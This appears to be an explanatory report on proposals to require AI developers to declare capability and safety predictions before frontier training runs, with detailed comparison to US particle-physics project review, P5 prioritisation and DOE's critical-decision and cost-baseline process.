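# Requiring stated predictions before large AI training runs, on the model of big-physics project review

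## What would it mean to require predictions before a training run?

Requiring predictions before large AI training runs is a proposed form of oversight for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Before training begins, a developer would write a pre-run declaration stating what it expects the new model to be able to do and how safe it expects the model to be. Someone with the authority to stop the project would have to approve the declaration before training could start. After training, testers would evaluate the model and score the developer on how accurate its predictions were.

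Big physics offers a precedent for requiring predictions before a training run. A team that wants to build a particle accelerator must tell reviewers what it will cost, when it will be ready and how well it will perform, and convince them that it is worth building. Years later, the team must show that the machine meets its targets. AI developers also spend very large sums on systems whose properties they cannot fully foresee, but they face much less outside review. How much of the physics procedure could carry over to AI depends first on what a training run is and who pays for it.

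### What a training run is

A training run is the computation that produces a model. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached, and their training runs have two main stages.

In pretraining, the first stage, a neural network repeatedly tries to predict the next fragment in an enormous quantity of text and other data. After each batch of attempts, the training software adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the error a little smaller. The average error at predicting text is the training loss. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the loss and so carries the same information. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor. Pachocki, who is chief scientist at OpenAI, regards most other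 methods in the field as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining yields.

A freshly pretrained model continues text and is not much use for anything else. Post-training makes it useful to people. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists solving science problems, writing code and being helpful, honest and harmless among the things reinforcement learning teaches. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Post-training also includes what Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs and outputs of AI development, describes as reasoning training, which lets a model think for longer before it answers.

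Predictions about a model need to cover both pretraining and the training that follows, because pretraining determines less of a model's ability than one might expect. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), a news report on Kaplan's data, three successive Claude models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet) had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason, but scored 137 on the index while o3 scored 149. The index scores come from varying test set-ups, so the small gaps deserve little weight, but a declaration that covered only pretraining would not have predicted the large ones.

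A rule would also have to define where a run begins and ends. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) count pretraining and post-training together as one final run, as do most people who talk about the cost of a model. But a developer can post-train the same pretrained model several times, so the rule would have to specify which rounds need a new declaration.

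### What the largest runs cost, and who pays

The most expensive single training run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's estimates as of July 2026. *The price of the frontier*, by the commentator Dror Poleg, charts these estimates and puts the increase since OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 at roughly tenfold. A decade ago the record was below one million dollars. These figures are rough and spread the price of the chips over their working life. An earlier Epoch AI study projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. It attributed 47 to 67 percent of the cost of developing a model to hardware, 29 to 49 percent to research staff and 2 to 6 percent to energy.

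The final training run, which produces a named model, accounts for a small part of a developer's research spending. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final runs. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took 22.6 percent and 12.3 percent of research computing. Developers learn from small experimental runs what a big one is likely to produce, so a requirement to state predictions before the final run would apply after much of the research money had been spent, but before the model existed.

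Total spending on computing is even larger. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A $500 million run would be a little over one percent of that quarter's spending, annualized. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. A single large data center is a commitment of similar size. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt site at $38 billion, plus $0.9 billion a year to operate it. Servers account for 60 percent of the total cost of owning one.

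The developers' executives decide to spend this money, much of which the companies have not yet earned. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, reports that Anthropic's November 2026 filing with the US securities regulator lists more than $895 billion in planned spending, about $448 billion of it due before the end of 2030. The company's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion and its net loss was $23.3 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, adds that it had returned to an operating loss. Outside capital has to fill the gap, and Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concluded from Anthropic's case that a shortage of capital is unlikely to stop the growth in computing any time soon. Investors have their own reasons to ask what the next model will be able to do, but they are interested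 in revenue, and a model that earns well can still be dangerous.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, observed that any firm in the United States could legally train a model of any size at any time without permission. Some governments now require developers to hand over information about their models, which is much less demanding than requiring them to get approval.

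### Prediction, gate and check

The requirement has three parts: a written prediction, a gate past which work may not continue until someone with authority approves it, and a check afterward in which someone compares the prediction with the result. A project can easily have some of these without the others.

It helps to see how a prediction differs from other things a developer might put in writing. Suppose a company is planning a run, and suppose there is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to score models) made up of 100 computer-security problems. The company could make any of these statements:

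| Kind of statement | Example | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Training will start on 1 March and use about 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. | The company changes its plans. |
| Prediction | The finished model will solve between 55 and 70 of the problems, with 80 percent probability. | The model solves 40, or 90. |
| Test result | The finished model solved 62. | The test was faulty. |
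| Threshold promise | If the model solves more than 80, the company will hold back its release until security improves. | The model solves 85 and the company releases it anyway. |

Requiring predictions before a training run tests how well a developer understands its own methods, while the result can still affect the decision to go ahead. A company with no idea what it was building could give accurate notice, run a careful test and keep its promise, but it could not reliably make good predictions. A fair check needs many predictions, because even a well-calibrated 80 percent range misses one time in five.

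Most of what developers have offered or considered so far falls in the other rows. Sixteen companies agreed at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 to assess the risks of their models before and during training, as appropriate. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, listed what they might disclose under that commitment before a run starts. The list is mainly notice: dates, the amount of computing, a description of the data, the computers' location, security measures, and who will test the model. One item is a real prediction, the model's expected capability level and whether it will approach any risk threshold. Belfield wants outsiders to compare that item with the others. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and computing budget, imply rough proportions between these quantities, and a company whose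 numbers did not fit together would need to explain the mismatch.

Belfield also argues that the paperwork would take little extra work, since companies must already have this information to plan a run. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* gives some support for this. It describes a team at Anthropic, Science of Scaling, whose job includes reducing uncertainty before the company commits the computing power. If developers already make forecasts for their own purposes, a requirement would mostly make them record those forecasts where others could hold them accountable. But a team that predicts how capable a model will be may have no method for predicting how safely it will behave.

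In November 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed a threshold promise. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the proposal at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity on OpenAI's measure falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, but admits to not knowing what they will be. Such a limit is a reasonable offer when prediction fails, because it works without anyone knowing which capabilities will appear beyond it. However, it requires a measure that can be compared across developers. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece and makes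 a simple comparison misleading. Pre-run declarations stated in perplexity would be hard to compare between companies for the same reason.

### Where the parts come from

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as intended, first proposed grading people on how well they predict a model's behaviour in posts published in 2023. They wanted more evidence that a developer understood a model than its passing some tests. Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* credits one of these posts and develops the idea into a governance proposal called "prediction evaluations". A developer sees how a model did on one set of tests and predicts how it will do on another, and a judge grades the predictions. Chan suggests that a regulator in a licensing system could treat a poor score as a reason to doubt the developer's safety claims.

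Chan's scheme includes a prediction, a check on it, and a possible link to a gate. But it applies to a model that already exists, so the developer can reason from earlier test results even if the regulator keeps it from running the new tests. Before a training run there is no model to examine, and the forecaster must work from smaller models and past trends. That kind of prediction is harder, so success under Chan's scheme would be weak evidence that developers could manage it.

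*Certified Safe* proposes that any training run above a high computing threshold should need a regulator's authorization before it begins. The developer's application would include estimates of how the model's capabilities would progress during training. Afterward the developer would run experiments to show that the model met a list of requirements for legal release. Since 2024, a computing threshold has become a less suitable trigger for such a rule. Radar Digital reports, again from Kaplan's post, that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records.

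At least one project has publicly predicted a training result and then checked it, without needing approval to proceed. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, May 2026) describes how Marin, an open research project, announced an expected loss of 2.252 before training a model with 129 billion parameters. The final loss was better than predicted, which was good for the people training the model but still a forecasting error. If the prediction had been about skill at breaking into computers, underestimating the model would have been worse than overestimating it. The run was also small, at about a thousandth of 10²⁶ operations, and loss is the easiest thing to predict about a model.

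### Why compare training runs with physics projects?

The analogy with physics is put together from separate sources. *Certified Safe* is modeled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, while Chan and Belfield start from practices within the AI industry. Physics is still a natural comparison because a big physics project is a large single commitment with an uncertain result, and experts review it before it is funded. Training runs partly share these features.

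A data center may be closer in scale to an accelerator than a training run is. It costs tens of billions of dollars, takes years to plan and then serves many training runs, much as one accelerator serves many experiments. A run costing a few hundred million dollars is more like one of those experiments. Requiring the declaration before a data center is built would cover the larger commitment, but the developer would know even less at that stage about the models it would train there.

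The results of a training run are hard to predict. OpenAI has published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a set of its own computer code that it kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the model-testing organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A forecaster who had extended the old trend would have badly underestimated the pace. Measures of what the models could do showed no matching jump, according to Radar Digital, and researchers do not agree on why. So even a forecaster who had predicted the acceleration could have been wrong about capabilities.

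Physicists, however, face a different sort of uncertainty. The builders of an accelerator commit to a beam energy, but not to what the beam will reveal about nature. AI developers are uncertain about what the machine itself will be able to do. It is not obvious whether a model's skill at chemistry, for example, is more like the beam energy or the discovery. This matters because nobody penalises a physics project for failing to predict its discoveries.

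Expert review is also harder to arrange, because a few competing companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. Kaplan says that AI developers rarely share data on their pretraining loss, and Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer view of where the company stands. Outside reviewers would need to see much more than these figures.

The most obvious difference is who pays. Governments fund large physics projects, so an agency that finds a forecast unconvincing can decline to fund the machine. No public agency controls the funding for a frontier training run, so a developer that disliked a reviewer's verdict could carry on with its investors' money unless a law or a contract stopped it.

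## How do physics panels choose between large projects?

US particle physics projects must compete for public money long before anyone holds them to a cost or a completion date. About once a decade, the Particle Physics Project Prioritization Panel (P5) ranks the proposals. The Department of Energy (DOE) and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the two federal agencies that pay for the field, then decide what to fund. Murayama (2026), in *DPF*, traces P5 to a 2002 recommendation and lists exercises in 2008, 2013 and 2023. Murayama, a Berkeley physicist, chaired the 2023 panel.

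US particle physics budgets are small next to AI spending. DOE Office of Science (2026) gives its high energy physics budget for fiscal 2026 as $1.235 billion, including $412.4 million for projects. The office says it provides about 85 percent of US particle physics funding. By Denain and Wu's estimate, OpenAI spent more on final training runs in 2024 than the office budgeted for those projects.

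### The 2023 exercise, step by step

Physicists began with a two-year community study known as Snowmass, which a division of the American Physical Society organizes. According to HEPAP (2024), the study produced hundreds of white papers and ended with a workshop in Seattle in July 2022. It had dozens of working groups, and each wrote a consensus report for its part of the field. HEPAP, the High Energy Physics Advisory Panel, was then the standing committee that advised both agencies.

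In November 2022, P5 was asked to write a ten-year plan that would fit either of two budgets. The baseline budget assumed an initial increase from the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, then growth of 3 percent a year. The less favourable one assumed 2 percent growth, which would leave the annual budget about 9 percent smaller after ten years. Nearly all of that loss would fall on new work, because projects already under way would use up the available money for several years. P5 concluded that under the lower budget the United States could no longer host the next big dark matter detector, and could pay for less than half of one abroad.

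The Particle Physics Project Prioritization Panel (P5) had 30 members, some from overseas. According to its report (Murayama and Heeger, 2023), the panel held four town halls at national laboratories between February and May 2023, each with 512 to 797 registrants. Three times as many people asked to make short remarks as the schedule could hold. Two online town halls followed, one of them only for early-career researchers. The panel held four closed meetings from the end of May to early August.

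Temporary panels meet in private so that members can speak freely, Murayama explained in HEPAP's *Public Meeting Minutes* (2023). A standing committee has to meet in the open, which may deter people from discussing sensitive matters.

Many experts in a field this small have a stake in some proposal, so excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would have left few people who understood the projects. P5 asked members to record their conflicts and state them during discussion. A member with a conflict could supply facts about a project but not give an opinion on it. The panel decided by consensus and never voted. Its leaders reasoned that if 30 people could not agree, thousands of physicists were unlikely to support the result. About 3,200 US scientists later signed a statement of support. The drawback of consensus is that outsiders cannot tell how close any decision was.

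The agencies heard preliminary recommendations in September and had a full briefing in November. Outside peer reviewers read the draft, and their comments made the report clearer but changed none of its recommendations. In December the panel presented the report to HEPAP, whose members and audience questioned it in public over two days. All twelve HEPAP members eligible to vote approved the report.

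### What a project had to offer

P5 sorted projects by what their construction would cost the US particle physics program and set minimum requirements for each size, which P5's *Budgetary Considerations* lists:

| Size | Scientific promise | Standing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large (over $250 million) | Discovery potential that could change the field's paradigm | World-leading and unique |
| Medium ($50–250 million) | Excellent discovery potential, or development of major tools | World-class and competitive |
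| Small (under $50 million) | Discovery potential, well-defined measurements or outstanding technology | World-class, and an excellent training ground |

The P5 panel looked first at the scientific merit of large and medium projects, and second at the maturity of their designs. It then considered the total cost of building and running each facility and funding the related research over 10 to 20 years. P5's full report, *Exploring the Quantum Universe* (2023), calls this last step holistic, meaning that the members used their judgment rather than a formula.

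P5 made most of its cuts for budget reasons. It put the cost of everything proposed at "many times" what the baseline would allow, though HEPAP's later report says only that it was more than double. The reasons for rejection varied. A US-based Higgs factory, a collider that would produce Higgs bosons in large numbers, would have needed an overall budget several times higher. Two teams proposed dark matter detectors of similar reach, and there was money for only one. A follow-up to Mu2e, a muon experiment, had to wait until the original had run. P5 liked the science of Spec-S5, a proposed sky survey, but judged its plan and cost estimate not mature enough. Five months later HEPAP's subpanel rated the same project "ready to initiate construction", meaning it could soon enter DOE's approval process. The two groups described the project's readiness differently because they were judging readiness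 for different things.

### Checking the cost estimates

Ranking projects under a fixed budget depends on accurate cost estimates. The previous P5, which reported in 2014, relied on some that were wrong by a factor of about three (Murayama and Heeger's slide gives the factor as "~π"). The 2023 panel therefore set up a subcommittee on costs, risks and schedule.

The subcommittee had twelve members and was led by Jay Marx of Caltech. Its charge, dated 1 March 2023, was to obtain and clarify information from the proponents of every project above $250 million. The subcommittee had to note the main assumptions, look for expensive items that the proponents had left out, consider what would happen if foreign partners did not deliver their share, and comment on operating costs. It was not to prepare estimates of its own. It delivered its findings on 30 June.

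This check was limited because the subcommittee could question a team's figure and put a range around it, but the figure still came from people who wanted the project built. Murayama told HEPAP that astronomers' last two decadal surveys had used third-party estimates instead. P5 called the subcommittee's review independent, but eleven of the twelve members worked at national laboratories, which build and host many of these projects. The members did have long experience of building such machines.

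For each project, the panel had three possible costs. It favoured projects whose cost estimates looked secure, and it chose a portfolio that fitted the budget to within a few percent. Ayana Arce, a HEPAP member, asked whether anyone had considered risks that could affect many projects at once, such as higher energy or material prices. Murayama answered that the subcommittee had looked at projects one at a time.

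The omission matters because the projects' cost errors may share a cause. Suppose five projects are each expected to cost $500 million, give or take $100 million. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error on the $2.5 billion total is $100 million × √5, or about $224 million. If they share a single cause, they add up to $500 million. Murayama's defence was that the gap between the two budget scenarios was much bigger than the known uncertainties in the projects. That is a fair reason to plan for both scenarios, but it does not help if all the projects go over budget together.

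A reviewer of AI training runs would face the same choice between questioning a developer's forecast and making a separate one. Questioning the forecast costs less and needs fewer staff, but all the numbers would then come from the developer's methods. Forecasts from different developers could also share an error if they all relied on the same scaling laws.

### CMB-S4, the project that came first

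P5 ranked its five major new projects and put CMB-S4 first. CMB-S4 would have used telescopes at the South Pole and in Chile to study the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, for signs that the universe expanded extremely fast in its first moments. DOE and NSF were to share the cost of around $800 million (McKenzie, 2024, *NSF Delays Cosmic Microwave Background Experiment*). P5 kept the project at full scope even under the lower budget.

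In May 2024, five months after HEPAP approved the ranking, NSF announced that it would not move CMB-S4 into its design stage in its current form. The buildings at the South Pole needed urgent repair because snow was piling up against them and bending their steel supports, and the pandemic had delayed the work by years. In the same week, HEPAP's subpanel rated the project "absolutely central" to the field's science and ready to start.

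P5 ranked CMB-S4 first even though the project depended on South Pole infrastructure that the panel had no mandate to examine. *CMB-S4* (Strait 2025) reports that NSF's polar office said in January 2022 that the Pole could not take the full project, and that the agency told scientists in April 2022 that the station was saturated. P5 received its charge that November, after both warnings. When a HEPAP member raised the problem at the December 2023 meeting, Murayama acknowledged the risk but explained that NSF's infrastructure costs were outside P5's scope.

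On 4 June 2025 the team submitted a new plan that would use telescopes only in Chile, share data with three existing experiments and cost about $400 million, less than half as much as before. DOE and NSF cancelled the project on 10 July in what Scientific American's *The U.S. Just Axed Its Boldest Cosmology Experiment in Generations* calls a "terse, unsigned statement".

Strait, who directed the project, gives this account as a personal view. By 2025 the existing experiments were on course to come within about a factor of two of the original goals if they coordinated their work, and the agencies did not think the remaining gain was worth $400 million. A DOE official also described the decision as weighing cost against benefit. For Strait, the deeper question is why the project took so long. DOE granted its first formal approval five years after the 2014 P5 report, and NSF never took the equivalent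 step. Neither agency took responsibility for the project or made it a top priority. The South Pole set off the crisis, but on Strait's account a project with a committed funder might have survived it.

P5 could do nothing about any of this because its recommendations are not binding. The two agencies "must decide what to do" with them (Cosmic Log, *America's particle physics plan gets a status update*, 2024). A forecast can also become outdated during review. The improvement CMB-S4 promised was enormous in 2013 but modest by 2025, mostly because other projects made progress in the meantime. Frontier models overtake one another within months, so a slow review of a training run could make its forecast outdated much sooner.

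### The European route

In Europe, the governments that fund particle physics also help set its priorities. The member states of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, fund it roughly in proportion to their national incomes and send delegates to its governing Council. Every several years the Council commissions an update of the European Strategy for Particle Physics. Scientists across the field submit proposals, a European Strategy Group drafts the update, and the Council decides whether to adopt it. Because the governments that adopt the strategy will also have to pay for it, a top priority is less likely to end up without a committed funder.

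The largest proposal before the 2026 update was the Future Circular Collider, a ring of about 91 kilometres under the countryside around Geneva. Its first stage, FCC-ee, would collide electrons with positrons to produce Higgs bosons in large numbers. In December 2025 the European Strategy Group recommended FCC-ee as the preferred option for CERN's next flagship machine. Even with a place in the strategy, construction would need a separate Council decision, which CERN scheduled for around 2028. The member states would also need to settle who pays by then.

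American plans depend on whether a Higgs factory can be built abroad. P5 ranked a contribution to such a factory third among its new projects, on condition that a specific design proved feasible. It suggested reconsidering a US machine if neither FCC-ee nor a Japanese alternative proved feasible. The European update in turn calls for CERN to keep supporting neutrino experiments outside Europe, which include the one Fermilab is building, and Fermilab's *Public PAC Report April 2026* (2026) welcomes that call.

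### What happened to the US advisory panel

The DOE Office of Science terminated HEPAP on 8 August 2025, after 58 years. It also terminated five other advisory committees, for fields from fusion to computing, some months after President Trump told agencies to eliminate unnecessary advisory bodies (McKenzie 2025, *DOE Consolidates Office of Science Advisory Committees*). A single Office of Science Advisory Committee took over the core functions of all six. It has 21 members, according to the Department of Energy, and its chair is Persis Drell, the physicist who coined P5's name. DOE's under secretary for science can appoint and remove members.

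HEPAP advised both agencies that fund particle physics, the Department of Energy (DOE) and the National Science Foundation (NSF). Under DOE's *Advisory Committee Charter*, the new committee advises DOE's Office of Science but not NSF, whose decision kept CMB-S4 away from the South Pole.

The new committee is already ranking projects. In March 2026, Under Secretary Gil (2026) asked it to name the new facilities the country most needs between 2026 and 2036, and suggested that it consider what it would choose with $2 billion, $4 billion or $6 billion. The method resembles P5's, but particle physics now competes with X-ray sources, supercomputers and fusion machines. The committee also has to consider how each facility would support the Genesis Mission, the administration's program for AI in science. The SCAC Facilities Subcommittee (2026) held an online town hall in September and planned to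 present its report in November.

Zhang (2026), in *DOE Science Committee Draws Concerns Over Limited Expertise*, reported in October that scientists thought DOE's new, smaller committee might not be equipped to plan the future of the physical sciences. In late November, AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026) carried the headline "DOE science committee reverts structure", so the single committee may not last in its original form.

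### Rival projects under one budget

P5 and the new committee both compare projects to judge which should go ahead with a given amount of money. No public body makes that comparison for AI training runs, which developers choose and fund themselves. A reviewer who received a pre-run declaration would have to decide whether one company's plan was acceptable on its own.

Reviewing training runs would be harder than P5's task in at least one respect. P5 had minimum requirements, but it seldom had to settle exactly how much scientific promise was enough, because the budget could not cover every project that met them. A reviewer of training runs would have no budget limit to narrow the choice and would need an absolute standard for how much risk is too much.

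A shared budget also gives teams a reason to challenge each other's forecasts, because an unrealistically low cost estimate for one project can take money from another. The same competition tempts every team to underestimate its own costs, which may have contributed to what went wrong in 2014. AI developers don't share a budget, so if one understates what its next model will be able to do, its competitors don't lose funding and lack this reason to challenge the forecast.

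A government could create a common budget for AI by capping the total computing power that developers may use for training. It would then have to choose among their proposals. P5's criteria would not help much, because P5 expects a large project to be unique and the leading AI companies are all training broadly similar general-purpose models.

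## How does a physics project state its targets and get checked against them?

A project that P5 recommends must still pass the Department of Energy's approval process before anyone can build it. *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets* (2026), known as Order 413.3C, contains the current rules. The department approved it on 5 August 2026 to replace Order 413.3B. It covers the department's construction and large equipment projects above $50 million, from accelerators to nuclear waste plants.

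The order gives each project five approval points, called critical decisions and numbered CD-0 to CD-4. The deputy secretary of energy makes these decisions for projects costing $1 billion or more, an under secretary for those costing at least $300 million but less than $1 billion, and the head of the relevant program office for those under $300 million. All of them may delegate this authority.

### The five critical decisions

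| Decision | What the project must show | What approval releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CD-0, mission need | A gap in the department's capabilities, with a rough cost range | Operating money for a conceptual design |
| CD-1, choice of approach | A comparison of alternatives, a conceptual design that outsiders have reviewed, and a preliminary cost range | Engineering and design money |
| CD-2, performance baseline | A design mature enough to support a firm cost, completion date, scope and minimum performance | Normally, permission to request construction money |
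| CD-3, start of construction | A final design, readiness to build and, above $100 million, another independent cost estimate | Construction money, up to the approved total |
| CD-4, completion | Evidence that the facility meets its minimum performance | The start of operations |

The statement of need at CD-0 is not supposed to name a particular machine, so the team can compare several solutions before CD-1. The comparison must be independent of the contractor that would build the chosen solution.

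The order allows some work to start early. A team may buy parts with long delivery times before CD-2, and may begin some permanent construction, such as pouring concrete, before CD-3 if the design is mature enough.

These gates work because the department controls the money. A project that gets its building or equipment through what the order calls alternative financing needs only CD-0 and CD-1, after which other laws and policies apply. Some very large projects also stay outside the process. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains nuclear weapons, is expanding its Kansas City site at an estimated cost of $6.4 billion. It is using lease-to-own agreements instead of a capital asset project, according to *DOE Project Streamlining*, a July 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

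### Setting the performance baseline

A project's forecasts become commitments at CD-2. The approval document must state the total project cost, the month and year of completion, the scope, and the minimum performance the facility must reach. Together these make up the performance baseline, which the department treats as its commitment to Congress. A project has only one original baseline, and earlier cost estimates do not count as commitments.

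For projects without nuclear hazards, the design must be mature enough to support a baseline with 70 to 90 percent confidence. Suppose a team expects a detector to cost $500 million on average, with a standard deviation of $60 million, and the possible costs follow a bell curve. The detector then has an 80 percent chance of costing less than about $550 million, so a team that chose 80 percent confidence would put $550 million in the baseline, including $50 million of contingency, or money for things that may go wrong. At 70 percent confidence the baseline would be about $531 million, and at 90 percent about $577 million.

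Because projects must set their baselines at a required confidence level, the baselines can be scored as forecasts. At 80 percent confidence, about one project in five should exceed its budget even if teams judge their risks well. But if half of a large group of projects exceeded their budgets, that would be strong evidence of bad forecasting.

The department also asks projects that cost $1 billion or more, or that are the first of their kind, to show before CD-2 that their new technology works. Each critical technology should have reached level 7 on a nine-level readiness scale, which roughly means that a full-scale prototype works in realistic conditions. AI developers could not meet an equivalent standard before training a frontier model, because a full-scale prototype would be the model itself. They can test their methods only on smaller models, which is closer to the level 4 that the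 order asks for at CD-1.

### Independent estimates

The Department of Energy does not let a project's owner be its only cost estimator at any stage, because of what it calls an "inherent conflict of interest". The second estimator must come from outside the line manager's chain of command.

The order distinguishes independent cost reviews from independent cost estimates. In a review, outsiders examine the project's own estimate and its assumptions. In an independent estimate, they use the same detailed technical and purchasing information to produce a separate figure. P5's cost subcommittee carried out a review. A project of $100 million or more needs an independent estimate before CD-2 and another before CD-3. Since 2011 Congress has written a similar rule into its annual spending laws, so the department cannot waive it.

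Reviewers also check whether the team can deliver the whole baseline. For projects of $300 million or more, the department's Office of Project Management runs this review and brings in outside experts. The program's own project management office reviews cheaper projects. Under the previous order, outside review started at $100 million, so programs now review more of the projects they want built.

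A committee of federal officials examines every project of $300 million or more before each decision from CD-1 onward. For billion-dollar projects, a board of senior officials then votes on a recommendation to the deputy secretary. Unlike P5's consensus, the vote goes into the minutes, but the deputy secretary does not have to follow the recommendation.

### What a performance target promises

The performance part of the baseline consists of key performance parameters, which are characteristics that would have a major effect on the project if changed. The order suggests stating them in measurable terms such as accuracy, capacity, processing rate or reliability. The documents should be clear enough to leave no doubt at completion about whether the project achieved its objectives.

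A parameter can have a threshold, the minimum value the project must reach by CD-4, and an objective, a more ambitious value the team hopes to reach but does not have to. Suppose an accelerator is designed for a beam power of 2 megawatts. The baseline might require half a megawatt at completion and list 1 megawatt as the objective, leaving the operators to reach full power later. The order allows for low thresholds because a facility may take years to reach its full capability. A low threshold is easy to pass, so meeting it may be little evidence of how well the team predicted the machine's performance.

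The parameters describe a working machine, not a discovery. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has a $272 million project to double the power capability of the accelerator that drives its neutron source. Berkeley Lab's Advanced Light Source Upgrade will replace a 32-year-old X-ray source with a new accelerator for about 2,000 researchers a year. The Oak Ridge project would meet its target by doubling the power capability, even if nobody ever made an important discovery with the neutron source.

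Physics teams therefore commit to targets that they can engineer and then measure once the machine is finished. Testers can also measure a model's skill at chemistry soon after training, but developers cannot design a model to have a particular level of skill the way engineers design a magnet.

### Checks during construction and at the end

After CD-2 the project reports its progress every month using earned value, a method that compares the work planned so far, the work completed and the money spent. If a team planned to complete $100 million of work by June, but has completed work budgeted at $80 million and spent $90 million on it, the project is $20 million behind schedule and $10 million over cost. Officials then rate the project green, yellow or red. Projects of $300 million or more also have a peer review at least once a year.

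The order makes an exception for supercomputers. Earned value applies to the buildings that house them, but the department tracks research, leases and software development through milestones and written updates. A training run is more like software development than constructing a building.

At CD-4, the federal project director verifies that the facility has met its parameters. The approval document must then record the scope, final cost, parameters met and completion date, and compare them with both the original CD-2 baseline and the latest approved one. The original targets therefore stay on record even if the project later changes them. The DOE Office of Science's *Energy Systems Acquisition Advisory Board (ESAAB) Process* (2013) suggests that the final presentation list the parameters set at CD-2 beside those achieved at CD-4. Under that procedure, contractors and laboratory staff could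 not attend the meeting where officials decided whether to approve the project.

### When a project misses

The first rule on misses applies before the baseline is set. If the top of the original CD-1 cost range grows by more than half before CD-2, the program must reconsider its choice of approach and get a revised CD-1 approved. For a project with a range of $400 million to $600 million, that would happen once the top passed $900 million. Growth before CD-2 does not normally count against the baseline, so a project could become 40 percent more expensive during design without triggering a reassessment and still finish officially on budget. But if a project requests construction money before CD-2, the top of its CD-1 range becomes its default baseline, and the cost approved at CD-2 may not exceed it.

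AI developers would have a similar reason to delay, because the later they make a prediction, the more they know and the easier it is to be right. A requirement that let developers revise their predictions until the last small experiment had finished would make those predictions more accurate, but would hide how much they had changed.

After CD-2, a project that cannot meet its approved cost, completion date, scope or performance has what the order calls a deviation. Moving part of the work into a separate project also counts, which makes it harder for a team to stay within budget by delivering less. The steps are then as follows:

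1. The project director promptly notifies management.
2. The program office arranges an independent analysis of the causes and writes a plan to correct them.
3. The official in charge decides whether to end the project or give it a new baseline, which is called rebaselining.
4. If the project continues, reviewers validate the new baseline and check whether the corrections are working.

Large changes go to the deputy secretary, including any that threaten the project's original purpose and any cost increase above $250 million or 50 percent of the original baseline, whichever is smaller. Increases are added together, so a team cannot avoid the limit by asking for several small ones. In 2013 the dollar limit was $100 million, according to the DOE Office of Science.

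Cancelling a project after CD-2 requires a written notice that gives the reasons, the effect on the department's mission, the money already spent and the cost of stopping. The cancelled project stays in the department's statistics. The department cancelled K Area Argus, a $79.4 million project at its Savannah River Site, after spending $23.2 million, and counted it as a failure to deliver the promised scope.

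The rules excuse changes that originate outside the department, such as new laws or budget cuts. They also waive the usual validation of a new baseline if the project will be cheaper, earlier or significantly better than promised. That makes sense for an accelerator, because its funders are happy to get more beam than they paid for. A rule for training runs would have to require investigation of surprises in both directions, because a model that exceeds its forecast may be more dangerous than one that falls short.

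### Three X-ray machines

The Department of Energy counts a project as successful if it delivers its original scope for no more than 110 percent of its baseline cost. The Linac Coherent Light Source-II (LCLS-II), an X-ray laser at SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California, had a CD-2 baseline of $1.045 billion and a final cost of $1.133 billion, according to the department's *FY 2026 Q3 Metrics Report* (2026). It passed, finishing about $16 million under its $1.1495 billion limit.

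LCLS-II was late, however. For projects that take more than five years to build, the department allows up to 20 percent more time than originally planned, and LCLS-II took even longer. It still counts as a success because the department scores schedules separately. The Advanced Photon Source Upgrade, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, passed both tests and finished in fiscal 2026 at its baseline cost of $815 million.

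The department's scorecard lists costs to the dollar but records only whether the scope was delivered. LCLS-II is listed as completed, so it met its minimum parameters, as CD-4 requires, but the scorecard does not show whether it exceeded them or by how much. For a training run, a yes or no would leave out the most useful result, which is how far the model's abilities were from the prediction.

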